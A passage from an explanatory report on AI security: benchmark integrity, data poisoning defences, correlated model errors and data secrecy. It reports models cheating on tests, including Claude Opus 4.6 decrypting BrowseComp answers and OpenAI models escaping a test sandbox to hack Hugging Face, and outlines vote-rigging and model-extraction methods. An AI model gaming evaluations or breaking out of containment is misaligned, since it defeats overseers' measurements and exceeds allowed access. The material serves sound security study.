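The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues believed that only some companies knew they could test many versions, and found no private models from academic labs. The operators replied that their policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several versions privately. A score based on votes from before a model's release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

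The model on the leaderboard also might not be the one people could use. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators, who wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that an experimental version of Llama 4 was customised to please human voters. The operators then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

### Rigging the votes

Outsiders can also try to change the ranking by voting dishonestly. The obvious method is to recognise the favoured model by its style and vote for it whenever it appears. But with more than 190 models on the site, each appeared in only about 1 percent of comparisons. An earlier study found that moving a model up one place took more than 10,000 interactions.

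Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe a more efficient way to rig votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Chatbot Arena's operators calculate all the scores together, so each vote slightly affects every model's score, even if the model wasn't in the comparison. An attacker can therefore help a model by, for instance, voting against the one ranked just above it. The attacker trains a classifier to recognise all the models from their answers, then casts whichever vote helps the favoured model most.

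Min and colleagues simulated this attack with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. A few hundred dishonest votes improved a model's rank, and in one longer simulation the model rose 15 places. They did not try the attack on the live site, which checks for unusual voting patterns and can limit votes from one internet address. A few hundred votes would be easier to hide from such checks than 10,000.

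### Models that search for the answers

In 2026, models began to identify which benchmark they were taking and look for its answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Claude Opus 4.6 did this in two of the 1,266 tasks in BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web. After hundreds of failed searches, the model inferred from the odd, very specific wording of a question that it might come from a test. It then went through known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp.

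The benchmark's makers had encrypted the answers, but the method and the password were in the public code. Claude wrote a decryption program, found a copy of the file in a format it could read, and decrypted all 1,266 answers. In one of the two cases, it then confirmed the answer with an ordinary search, while in the other it submitted the decrypted answer without this check.

The model tried the same approach in 16 other tasks but failed for technical reasons. Two answers out of 1,266 hardly affect a score. But the encryption was meant to keep questions from accidentally ending up in training data, and it did not stop a model that set out to read them. Anthropic had not forbidden such searches.

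OpenAI's models went much further in a test on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills from Berkeley researchers. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards for the test. The models escaped from their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts data sets and models, to look for the answers. Anthropic, Microsoft and the Chinese company Z.AI also use ExploitGym. When many developers use the same benchmark, anyone who stores its answers can become a target for all their models.

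AI models often cheat on tests of hacking skills. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Under normal conditions, the models passed an average of 41.5 percent of the tasks, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. They cheated by looking up published solutions and reading answers from the testing software. The strictest warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more after a warning.

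The UK's AI Security Institute found lower rates in its own tests, where five models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures include other forbidden actions, such as attacks on computers outside the test, and the institute regards them as minimum estimates. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, so their rates are hard to compare.

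### Held-out tests

A held-out test, whose questions only a small group can see, helps against leaks because a model is unlikely to have memorised the questions or to find them online. It doesn't protect against faulty scoring software, and it is no better than a public test at finding a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't contain.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret once testing starts. Many commercial models run only on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues point out that such developers can collect every prompt that Chatbot Arena sends to their models. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent.

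"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much a developer could gain by training on prompts from Chatbot Arena. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. The result is still good evidence that training on data from a test can help a model on similar questions.

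The best-known dispute over a held-out test concerns FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record score on it. The following month, it became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the collection and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on this material, and planned to check results on a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

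Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from access without training on the problems, for example by comparing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Private testing on Chatbot Arena gives developers the same advantage. An agreement about training alone is therefore not enough, and the makers of a held-out test also need to disclose who has seen it.

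Secrecy makes benchmarks harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI could find the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them, and BenchJack needs a benchmark's code. Benchmark makers can reduce this problem by publishing the scoring software while keeping the questions private. In principle, this would still have let outsiders find the main flaws in eight of the ten benchmarks in the table.

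Publishing votes helps attackers as well as auditors. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but the rules of April 2026 mention only portions of the data. Min and colleagues used published votes for their simulation, and one version of their attack requires them. Another version needs only the public scores, so withholding the votes would hinder outside auditors more reliably than it would stop a determined attacker.

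Benchmark developers can also publish what models did during the test. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, used language models to read every run, and people then checked each suspected exploit by hand. The released list includes every deliberate attempt they found, along with eleven borderline cases that they did not count, so outsiders can dispute their decisions.

### Renewed questions and several tests

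Replacing a benchmark's questions makes leaked copies of the old ones useless, until the new questions leak too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend private tests or questions that a program generates for each test. Test makers have to keep the difficulty constant, or a change in scores may reflect the questions rather than the models.

Generated questions can also be predictable. A program usually creates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same questions. OWE-Bench gives trying a generator's private seeds as an example of an exploit, since an agent that finds the right seed can reproduce the hidden test. If a generator has only 10,000 possible seeds, an agent can try them all. NetArena was designed to generate new tasks, but the 5,000 answers for one part of it were still public.

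Using several benchmarks helps if they have different weaknesses. If three benchmarks each have an independent 50 percent chance of being open to a particular trick, there is a 12.5 percent chance that the trick will work on all three. But benchmarks often have similar designs. In six of the ten that Wang, Li and colleagues audited, the main flaw was that the agent shared the scorer's environment or could alter its results. A company that compared models on those six would have less protection than six independent benchmarks would give.

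A combination of different methods, such as automatic tests, human votes and private questions, should be harder to cheat and can reveal when a model has learned one test too well. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard but brought little benefit on other tasks, so the ArenaHard result alone would have overstated the model's improvement.

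## What varied data sources can and cannot do

Using several benchmarks protects a buyer only if the benchmarks have different weaknesses, and the same is true of sources of training data. The effect of diversity also depends on whether it is across systems or within one corpus, because varied sources within one corpus can make a successful attack more likely.

### The arithmetic of separating and mixing

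Suppose twenty organisations each run one AI system, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of compromising any given data source. If all twenty systems learn from the same corpus, then 5 percent of the time they all fail together, and otherwise none of them fails. If each system has its own corpus, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. But the chance that at least one fails is

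1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The expected number of failures is 20 × 0.05 = 1 in both cases. Separate corpora make a total failure almost impossible but small failures more frequent.

Now suppose the organisations combine all twenty sources into one corpus and train every system on it. If a single source can hold enough poisoned data to compromise a system, the attacker needs to succeed with only one of the twenty. The chance of succeeding with at least one is 64 percent, and every system then fails.

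| Arrangement | At least one system fails | All twenty fail | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, shared by all | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Twenty sources, one per system | 64% | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Twenty sources mixed, shared by all | 64% | 64% | 12.8 |

An army that can carry on with nineteen of its twenty systems working should prefer separate data sources. If any one of the twenty could leak the same secret, a single shared source is safer, because the attacker's chance of compromising at least one system is 5 percent rather than 64 percent. The organisations could also guard that one source with the money they would otherwise spread over twenty.

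The result for the mixture assumes that compromising one source is enough for the attack to succeed. If the attack needed more than a tenth of all the documents, and each source supplied a twentieth, the attacker would have to compromise at least three sources, which has a 7.5 percent chance of happening. For simple backdoors, the mixture result is probably more accurate, because about 250 documents were enough in corpora of very different sizes. Dilution should work better against false claims about well-covered subjects.

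### Learning from sources that may be hostile

In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on what anyone can learn from a single pool of partly corrupted data. If an attacker can rewrite each example with probability α, no training method can guarantee an error rate below

α / (1 − α),

however many examples there are.

Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of the 1,000 vehicle pictures in a collection. Among the 900 unaltered pictures, 100 show an unusual type of lorry with the label "civilian". The attacker's 100 pictures all show the same type of lorry with the label "military". The training program now has 100 examples of each label and no way to determine which are false. If it learns the false label, the model will misjudge every lorry of this type, which is 100/900 or 11 percent of real cases. A larger collection doesn't help, because the number of poisoned pictures grows in proportion.

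*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) shows that the limit disappears if the developer knows which examples came from which source. The attacker may control any minority of the sources and change everything in them, even after seeing all the data. The result assumes that the honest sources all draw their examples at random from the same population. The model's error can then get arbitrarily close to the best possible if each source supplies enough examples.

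Coin tosses show why the labels on the sources matter so much. Twenty people each toss the same fair coin 10,000 times and report how often it landed heads, and four of them are liars. If someone pools all the tosses, the liars can claim nothing but heads and move the estimate from 50 to 60 percent. If the reports stay separate, nearly all the honest ones will lie between 49 and 51 percent, and a claim of 100 percent gives itself away. To pass as honest, the liars have to report about 51 percent, which moves the average by only 0.2 points. (Qiao and Valiant studied estimation from untrusted batches of this kind in 2018.)

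For models, Konstantinov and colleagues measure how far apart two sources are by their discrepancy:

d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = max over h of |Rᵢ(h) − Rⱼ(h)|

Here h runs through every model the developer might train, and Rᵢ(h) is that model's error rate on source i. The method keeps a source if it is close to at least half of the others, and trains on everything it has kept. Because most sources are honest, each one that passes must resemble at least one honest source. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the model's error exceeds the best possible by at most about

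1/√(km) + α/√m,

where k is the number of honest sources, m the number of examples in each, and α the hostile share. With 16 honest sources out of 20 and 10,000 examples in each, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.002 = 0.0045. An honest organisation that used only its own data would get 1/√m = 0.01. Honest parties therefore gain from sharing even when a fifth of the others are hostile, which is an argument against Comiter's advice not to share by default.

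The gain depends on keeping the sources separate. If the developer merges them and trains by any method that ignores where the examples came from, then on some populations an attacker who controls a fifth of the sources can push the error above 3 percent in more than one attempt out of twenty, however much data there is. Having many small sources also does not make up for a lack of large ones. In the extreme case, where each source supplies a single example, the developer cannot compare sources and is no better off than with one pool.

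The open web meets few of the theorem's conditions. Honest websites don't all draw on the same population, and an honest site about an unusual subject may look as odd as a hostile one. Konstantinov and colleagues cite Qiao's proof that when honest sources cover different kinds of input, a developer can still learn a reliable model for each source but not one model for all of them. The theorem also doesn't account for the computation required, and nobody can compare two sources on every neural network they might train.

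Backdoors are a further difficulty because the theorem concerns average error, which a backdoor hardly affects. The filter would probably miss the poisoned examples too. If an attacker changes 10 of a source's 10,000 examples, the discrepancy changes by at most 0.001, while chance differences between honest sources with 10,000 examples each are around 0.01. The method is good at excluding a source that is bad throughout, but it is poor at finding a few bad documents in a good source.

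### Training many models and letting them vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to protect against a few bad examples without having to find them. It works in three steps:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which assigns the example to one of k partitions. The number depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
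2. The developer trains a separate model on each partition, with fixed random settings, so that the same partition always produces the same model.
3. All k models classify each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Each example that an attacker adds or removes affects only one partition, and so at most one vote. Turning a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result therefore cannot change as long as the attacker makes no more than

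ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, n₂ goes up by one.) This number is the certificate for that input.

Suppose 34 of 50 models classify a picture as a stop sign, 11 as a speed limit sign and 5 as something else. The stop sign leads by 23 votes, so the certificate is ⌊23/2⌋ = 11. In the worst case, the attacker adds 11 pictures that land in 11 different partitions, and each switches one vote from stop sign to speed limit sign. The stop sign still wins by 23 to 22, but a twelfth picture could change the result. Rewriting an existing picture counts as two changes because it removes one example and adds another.

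The certificate doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's method or on the models failing independently. It also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, unless the trigger alone would fool models trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi tried the method on handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training pictures), everyday objects (CIFAR-10, 50,000) and German traffic signs (39,209). The table gives the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test pictures were both correctly classified and certified. The training times are for one graphics processor.

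| Data set | Partitions | Accuracy | Changes tolerated | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Objects | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Objects | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 50 pictures. On the harder tasks, the method reduces accuracy considerably and protects against very little poison, since nine pictures are 0.018 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set. Adding partitions raises the highest possible certificate, which is about half the number of partitions, but leaves each model less data to learn from. With 250 partitions, the average CIFAR-10 model was right only 35 percent of the time, and so many models disagreed that the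 certificates shrank.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then train first on all the pictures without their labels. With 1,000 partitions, this version was 89 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 false labels. But all the models depend on one shared collection of pictures, and the certificate no longer holds if someone tampers with it.

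A developer can also choose the hash so that everything from one source goes into the same partition. The certificate is then measured in hostile sources instead of hostile examples. With the twenty sources from the earlier example and a unanimous vote, the attacker would have to compromise at least ten. If each source has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance of that is about 1 in 90 million, compared with 64 percent for the mixture. But each source would have to be large enough to train a decent model by itself.

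Later work has improved the trade-off somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each example to several models in a planned pattern, so that each model trains on more data. Another version holds a run-off between the two leading classes. There may not be much more to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote training is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the training method makes the most of its data.

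### Votes among language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tried the method on language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Text is harder to certify than a class label because each token depends on the ones before it, there are about 50,000 tokens to choose from, and two models may split the vote by giving the same advice in different words. They therefore distinguish two guarantees. An answer is stable if a given amount of poison cannot change it at all, and valid if that amount cannot turn it into a particular harmful answer.

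The researchers first used 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools. They split these into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on each. The models' vote picked the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to get a different valid tool call, close to the maximum of 250.

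Running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median certificate to 163.

The guarantees were much weaker for preference training, where Ghitu and Wicker split pairs of better and worse answers into only 20 partitions. On a model with 2 billion parameters, plain voting could guarantee that the first token of the answer would stay the same despite nine changed examples for fewer than 10 percent of prompts. A run-off raised this to 42 percent. Even against a single changed example, the guarantee covered only six to eight tokens of an answer on average. Voting did better in practice than its guarantees. An attack that altered a tenth of the preference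 data succeeded up to 49 percent of the time against a single model, but at most 6 percent of the time against the vote.

Neither test covers pretraining. All the voters start from copies of one pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect all of them, and the certificate would not account for it.

Extending the method to pretraining would greatly limit the size of each model. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer needs about 500 models, even if they all agree. Divided among 500 models, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens leaves 20 billion for each. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 1 billion parameters. The developer would have 500 of these small models instead of one with 500 billion parameters. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes the same problem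 with voting defences in general, which can require thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

### Do different models fail on different cases?

The certificates hold no matter how similar the models are. But the chance that twenty separate systems all fail is tiny only if they fail independently, and much of the benefit of asking a second model to check the first also depends on independence.

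*Picking on the Same Person* tested how shared training data affect this. Groups of models learned to predict different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all the models in a group learned from the same sample of people. In the other, each had a sample of its own, of equal size and from the same survey. The measure was

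H = (share of people whom every model gets wrong) / (product of the models' error rates).

If three models each misjudge 10 percent of people and their errors are independent, all three would be expected to misjudge the same person in 0.1 percent of cases. If all three actually misjudge the same person in 1 percent of cases, H is 10.

H, averaged over 25 runs, was generally higher when the models shared a sample, with some exceptions. The individual models' error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference in H. That difference shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from one survey are much alike. This is another reason not to rely on dividing one collection among several systems.

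Sharing a pretrained model had less predictable effects. Models trained from scratch on a collection of celebrity photographs failed together more often than models built on CLIP, which was pretrained on pictures and their captions. One suggested explanation is that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning the photograph collection's quirks.

For language models, the largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one leaderboard, with 71 models and questions that each had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did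 more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity rises with ability.

Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen language model ranked highest. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews, but in the simulation about 20 percent got none. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom any competent employer would reject, so shared error explains only part of the difference.

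More recent studies suggest that the leading companies' models are still far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. They were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much statistical information as

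n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For these three judges the result is 1.4. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.8.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The table applies the formula to all three studies.

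| Source | Models | Error correlation | Equivalent independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | three leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | a team of small models | 0.59 | 1.7 of 30 |

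Choosing models from different companies did not reliably lower the correlation between them. On the same questions, Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports a higher correlation between model families (0.60) than within them (0.48), though the groups also differed in model size.

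Mixing strong and weak models produced more varied errors. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's vote was correct 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models in the table. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar loss. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer.

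The average correlation between pairs of systems can also understate the risk that all of them fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs predicted about 2 percent. Seventeen cases are few, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model. Still, an organisation that cares about total failure should count how often all its systems fail together rather than rely on the average correlation.

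None of these studies shows that shared training data cause the correlation. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, which could also make models fail together, and the correlation between leading models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell only slightly on the other. Similar training methods are another possible cause. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 small models and found that which prompts got past a model's safety training depended much more on the particular pretraining run than on the choice of training data.

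Whether models make the same everyday mistakes is also a poor guide to how far poison will spread among them. Two companies' models may make the same mistakes even though poison in one company's private data can never reach the other, and models that make quite different mistakes may have learned from the same poisoned page. There is more direct evidence that variety helps against evasion attacks. Alecci and colleagues found that these attacks transferred less well when the surrogate and victim models differed in architecture or in the balance of their classes.

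### Copied sources and text written by models

Twenty data sets with different names may share much of their content. Suppose each of the twenty corpora includes articles from the same news agency, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of compromising that agency. The chance that all twenty systems fail then rises from 1 in 10²⁶ to at least 1 in 100, however different the rest of the data are. Many open text corpora have a similar overlap because they draw on Common Crawl.

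Copying also lets one attacker pose as many sources. The filter of Konstantinov and colleagues accepts a source that resembles half of the others, so someone who runs eleven of twenty websites can get all eleven accepted and the nine honest ones rejected. The Pravda network already publishes the same material on many sites. A vote with one partition per website has the same weakness, because registering more websites is cheap.

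Exact copies are the easiest to deal with. A developer can delete duplicates, and in partition-and-vote training identical examples always land in the same partition, where they can change only one model's vote. Reworded copies, which language models can now produce at almost no cost, pass as new documents and end up in many partitions.

Developers create hidden links between their data sources when they train on text that another model has written. If twenty developers use the same model to write or clean up their training examples, that model is a shared source, even if they have no data set in common. Esfandiari and colleagues point out that models trained on data from querying existing models can pass poison along, though they did not measure how often this happens. The paraphrasing test by Graf and colleagues suggests that fluent propaganda would survive paraphrasing much more often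 than nonsense triggers.

Outsiders may notice such a link only by its effects. Kim and colleagues compared several models, including Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both were wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and on 99.87 percent of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A customer who had bought both for variety would in effect have had two copies of the same model.

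## What restricting access to data can and cannot do

A customer can learn that two models share training data only if their developers disclose it. Yet to protect against theft, Comiter mainly recommends that organisations share as little of their data as possible. How much this secrecy helps depends on which attack an organisation fears and whether the attacker could get the same advantage without the data.

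### Permission to read and permission to change

An organisation can restrict who may read a data set and who may change it, and the two restrictions limit different attacks. Anyone can read a published data set, but only its makers can change the official copy. On VirusTotal, strangers can add files but cannot download the whole collection.

| What the attacker does | Restricting who can read | Restricting who can change |
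|---|---|---|
| Trains a surrogate on a stolen copy | prevents it | no effect |
| Searches the data for artefacts | prevents it, unless the makers' methods are public | no effect |
| Alters the stored data | makes it harder to plan | prevents it |
| Poisons web pages before anyone collects them | helps only if it hides which pages the developer uses | no effect |
| Sends questions to the finished model | no effect | no effect |

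The fullest official advice on both restrictions is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends encryption and access controls to limit reading. To limit changes, it recommends hashes, digital signatures and a ledger that people can add to but not delete from. Whoever revises the data signs the revision. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop and look for the change.

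A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true. A file that was poisoned before it was signed will still have a valid signature. The agencies therefore want developers to check data before storing them, which is difficult with billions of web pages.

### Comiter's rule and his own counter-example

Comiter thought organisations protect passwords well but treat data sets as "soft" assets that anyone may copy. For critical systems, he wanted written sharing policies with no informal exceptions. He also suggested encrypting data separately for each user and application, which would make it easier to trace an improper copy to the person responsible.

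Federated learning, which the NSA guidance also describes, is an alternative to sharing data. Each branch of an armed force would train on its own data and send only the resulting changes in the model to a central program, which would combine them. A thief who broke into one branch would get only that branch's data. But every branch can still influence the common model, so federated learning protects better against theft than against poisoning.

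Comiter also describes a case in which secrecy fails completely. Suppose an air force trains a program to recognise an enemy's aircraft from their radar signatures, encrypts the data perfectly and detects every intrusion into its systems. The enemy can still point a radar at its own aircraft, build a similar data set and train a surrogate model on it.

The enemy can also poison the data without touching the database, by changing how its aircraft look to radar while the other side is collecting. It has reason to do this whenever someone might be collecting. Stealth aircraft already do something similar in peacetime, when they often fly with reflectors that make them easier to see on radar. The reflectors help air traffic controllers, but they also hide the aircraft's true signature from foreign observers.

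Comiter probably makes the surrogate attack sound too easy. The enemy knows its own aircraft but may not know the other side's radar or how it processes the signal. In the motion-sensor experiments, attacks transferred poorly between data from different devices. The enemy may also lack signatures of the other aircraft that the program has to recognise. Nobody has published a test of this case.

The example shows that secrecy protects some data sets much better than others. Comiter wanted organisations to consider this before they build a system, in what he called an AI suitability test. They would weigh the system's value, how easy it is to attack, the damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without it, and the alternatives. If an enemy can easily rebuild the data, the right decision may be to leave the final judgment to a person, or not to use AI at all.

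### Ways round a secret data set

An attacker who can't steal the training data can most simply collect similar data. In the transfer experiments, surrogates trained on separate data often worked, though having the victim's own examples usually helped on the larger image collections. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital program that judges patients' pain from their faces. An outsider trying to obtain drugs by deception could photograph faces but wouldn't know which of the many medical pain scales the hospital used. The list of labels may therefore be worth keeping secret even when the pictures are easy to replace. Companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely their labelled data.

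An attacker who can send inputs to the victim can also let the victim label the data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They started with a small set of handwritten digits, asked the victim to classify them, and trained a surrogate on its answers. They then made a new input from each old one:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x))

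Here F_c(x) is the surrogate's score for the class *c* that the victim assigned to x, and λ sets the size of the change. The new inputs lie in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, so the victim's outputs for them are especially informative about the victim's boundaries between classes. Each round doubles the collection, so a hundred inputs become 6,400 after six rounds.

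Altered digits developed on the surrogate fooled a model hosted by MetaMind 84 percent of the time, one hosted by Amazon 96 percent of the time, and one hosted by Google 89 percent of the time. These were easy conditions for an attack, because digits are simple and the alterations were large enough to see.

Later work showed that the attacker's inputs need not resemble the victim's data. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz sent unrelated photographs to a victim model and trained a copy on its answers. They produced a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's older language models for less than $20. This shows that answers can reveal a model's actual parameters, although one layer isn't a usable surrogate.

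The system's owner can limit the number of queries or watch for suspicious ones, but Comiter points out that queries are hard to interpret. A user who sends a content filter the same image a hundred times may be testing new software or looking for a way past the filter. A military system may accept no queries from outsiders, but an enemy can capture a drone and take the model from it, just as anyone can buy a self-driving car and take its model. An attacker who has the model no longer needs a surrogate or the training data.

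Finally, an attacker may be able to recover training data from the model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 querying ChatGPT and obtained more than 10,000 passages that it had memorised word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got it to reproduce 95.8 percent of one book almost exactly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel without a bypass, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced only 4 percent before it refused to continue.

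These results matter a great deal for copyright and privacy, but less for the attacks Comiter feared. Models memorise text best when it appears many times in the training data, and an attacker can usually find such text elsewhere. Recovering a whole private data set is much harder. The risk is greater if a developer fine-tunes a model on a small secret collection. The NSA guidance recommends that organisations generally classify a model's output at the same level as the input data.

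Differential privacy, which the agencies also recommend, limits how much any single example can influence the model. A training method M has this property if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model. With ε = 0.1, one example can make any outcome at most 1.105 times as likely, so the model reveals little about that example. This also limits the effect of poisoning, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. With 250 of them, the factor is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, so the guarantee offers no protection. Differential privacy also does little against surrogates, since it preserves the general patterns the attacker wants to copy.

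### What outsiders find in open data

Secrecy can prevent outsiders from finding harmful material in a data set. The index of the LAION-5B picture collection was public, and in December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The index included a score estimating how likely each picture was to be unsafe, which Thiel used to choose which addresses to check. He compared hashes of the pictures with those of known abuse images, so that he didn't have to look at them. He found more than 3,000 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000.

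LAION withdrew the collection. It then worked with child protection organisations and, in August 2024, released a new version without 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Developers had already trained image generators on the old version, and many still had copies.

The open index was also a risk, because it could lead people to the images. But nobody outside a company could have made the same discovery in a private collection. Comiter accepts that security conflicts with checks for fairness, which often depend on published data and models. His example is a program that helps decide who gets bail. He suggests letting a trusted third party examine the system instead of publishing everything. This compromise is sensible, but an appointed auditor may check only what the contract covers. LAION hadn't hired Thiel, and anyone with a different question could have searched the same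 index.

Secrecy also leaves each organisation with less data. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, honest organisations learn more accurate models by sharing, even if a minority of the others are hostile. An army that refuses to share pictures of a rare vehicle may protect them from theft but end up with several programs that all recognise the vehicle badly.

### Should security depend on a secret?

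In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtains the machine and its instructions, as long as the key stays secret. Enemies often learn a design eventually, and replacing a key is much easier than replacing every machine.

Research on evasion attacks gives some support to this principle. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences whose designs they knew. Seven worked mainly by making gradients hard for an attacker to use, and they got past six of these completely and the seventh partly. A defence that fails once someone studies it is of little use in a system that will be in service for twenty years.

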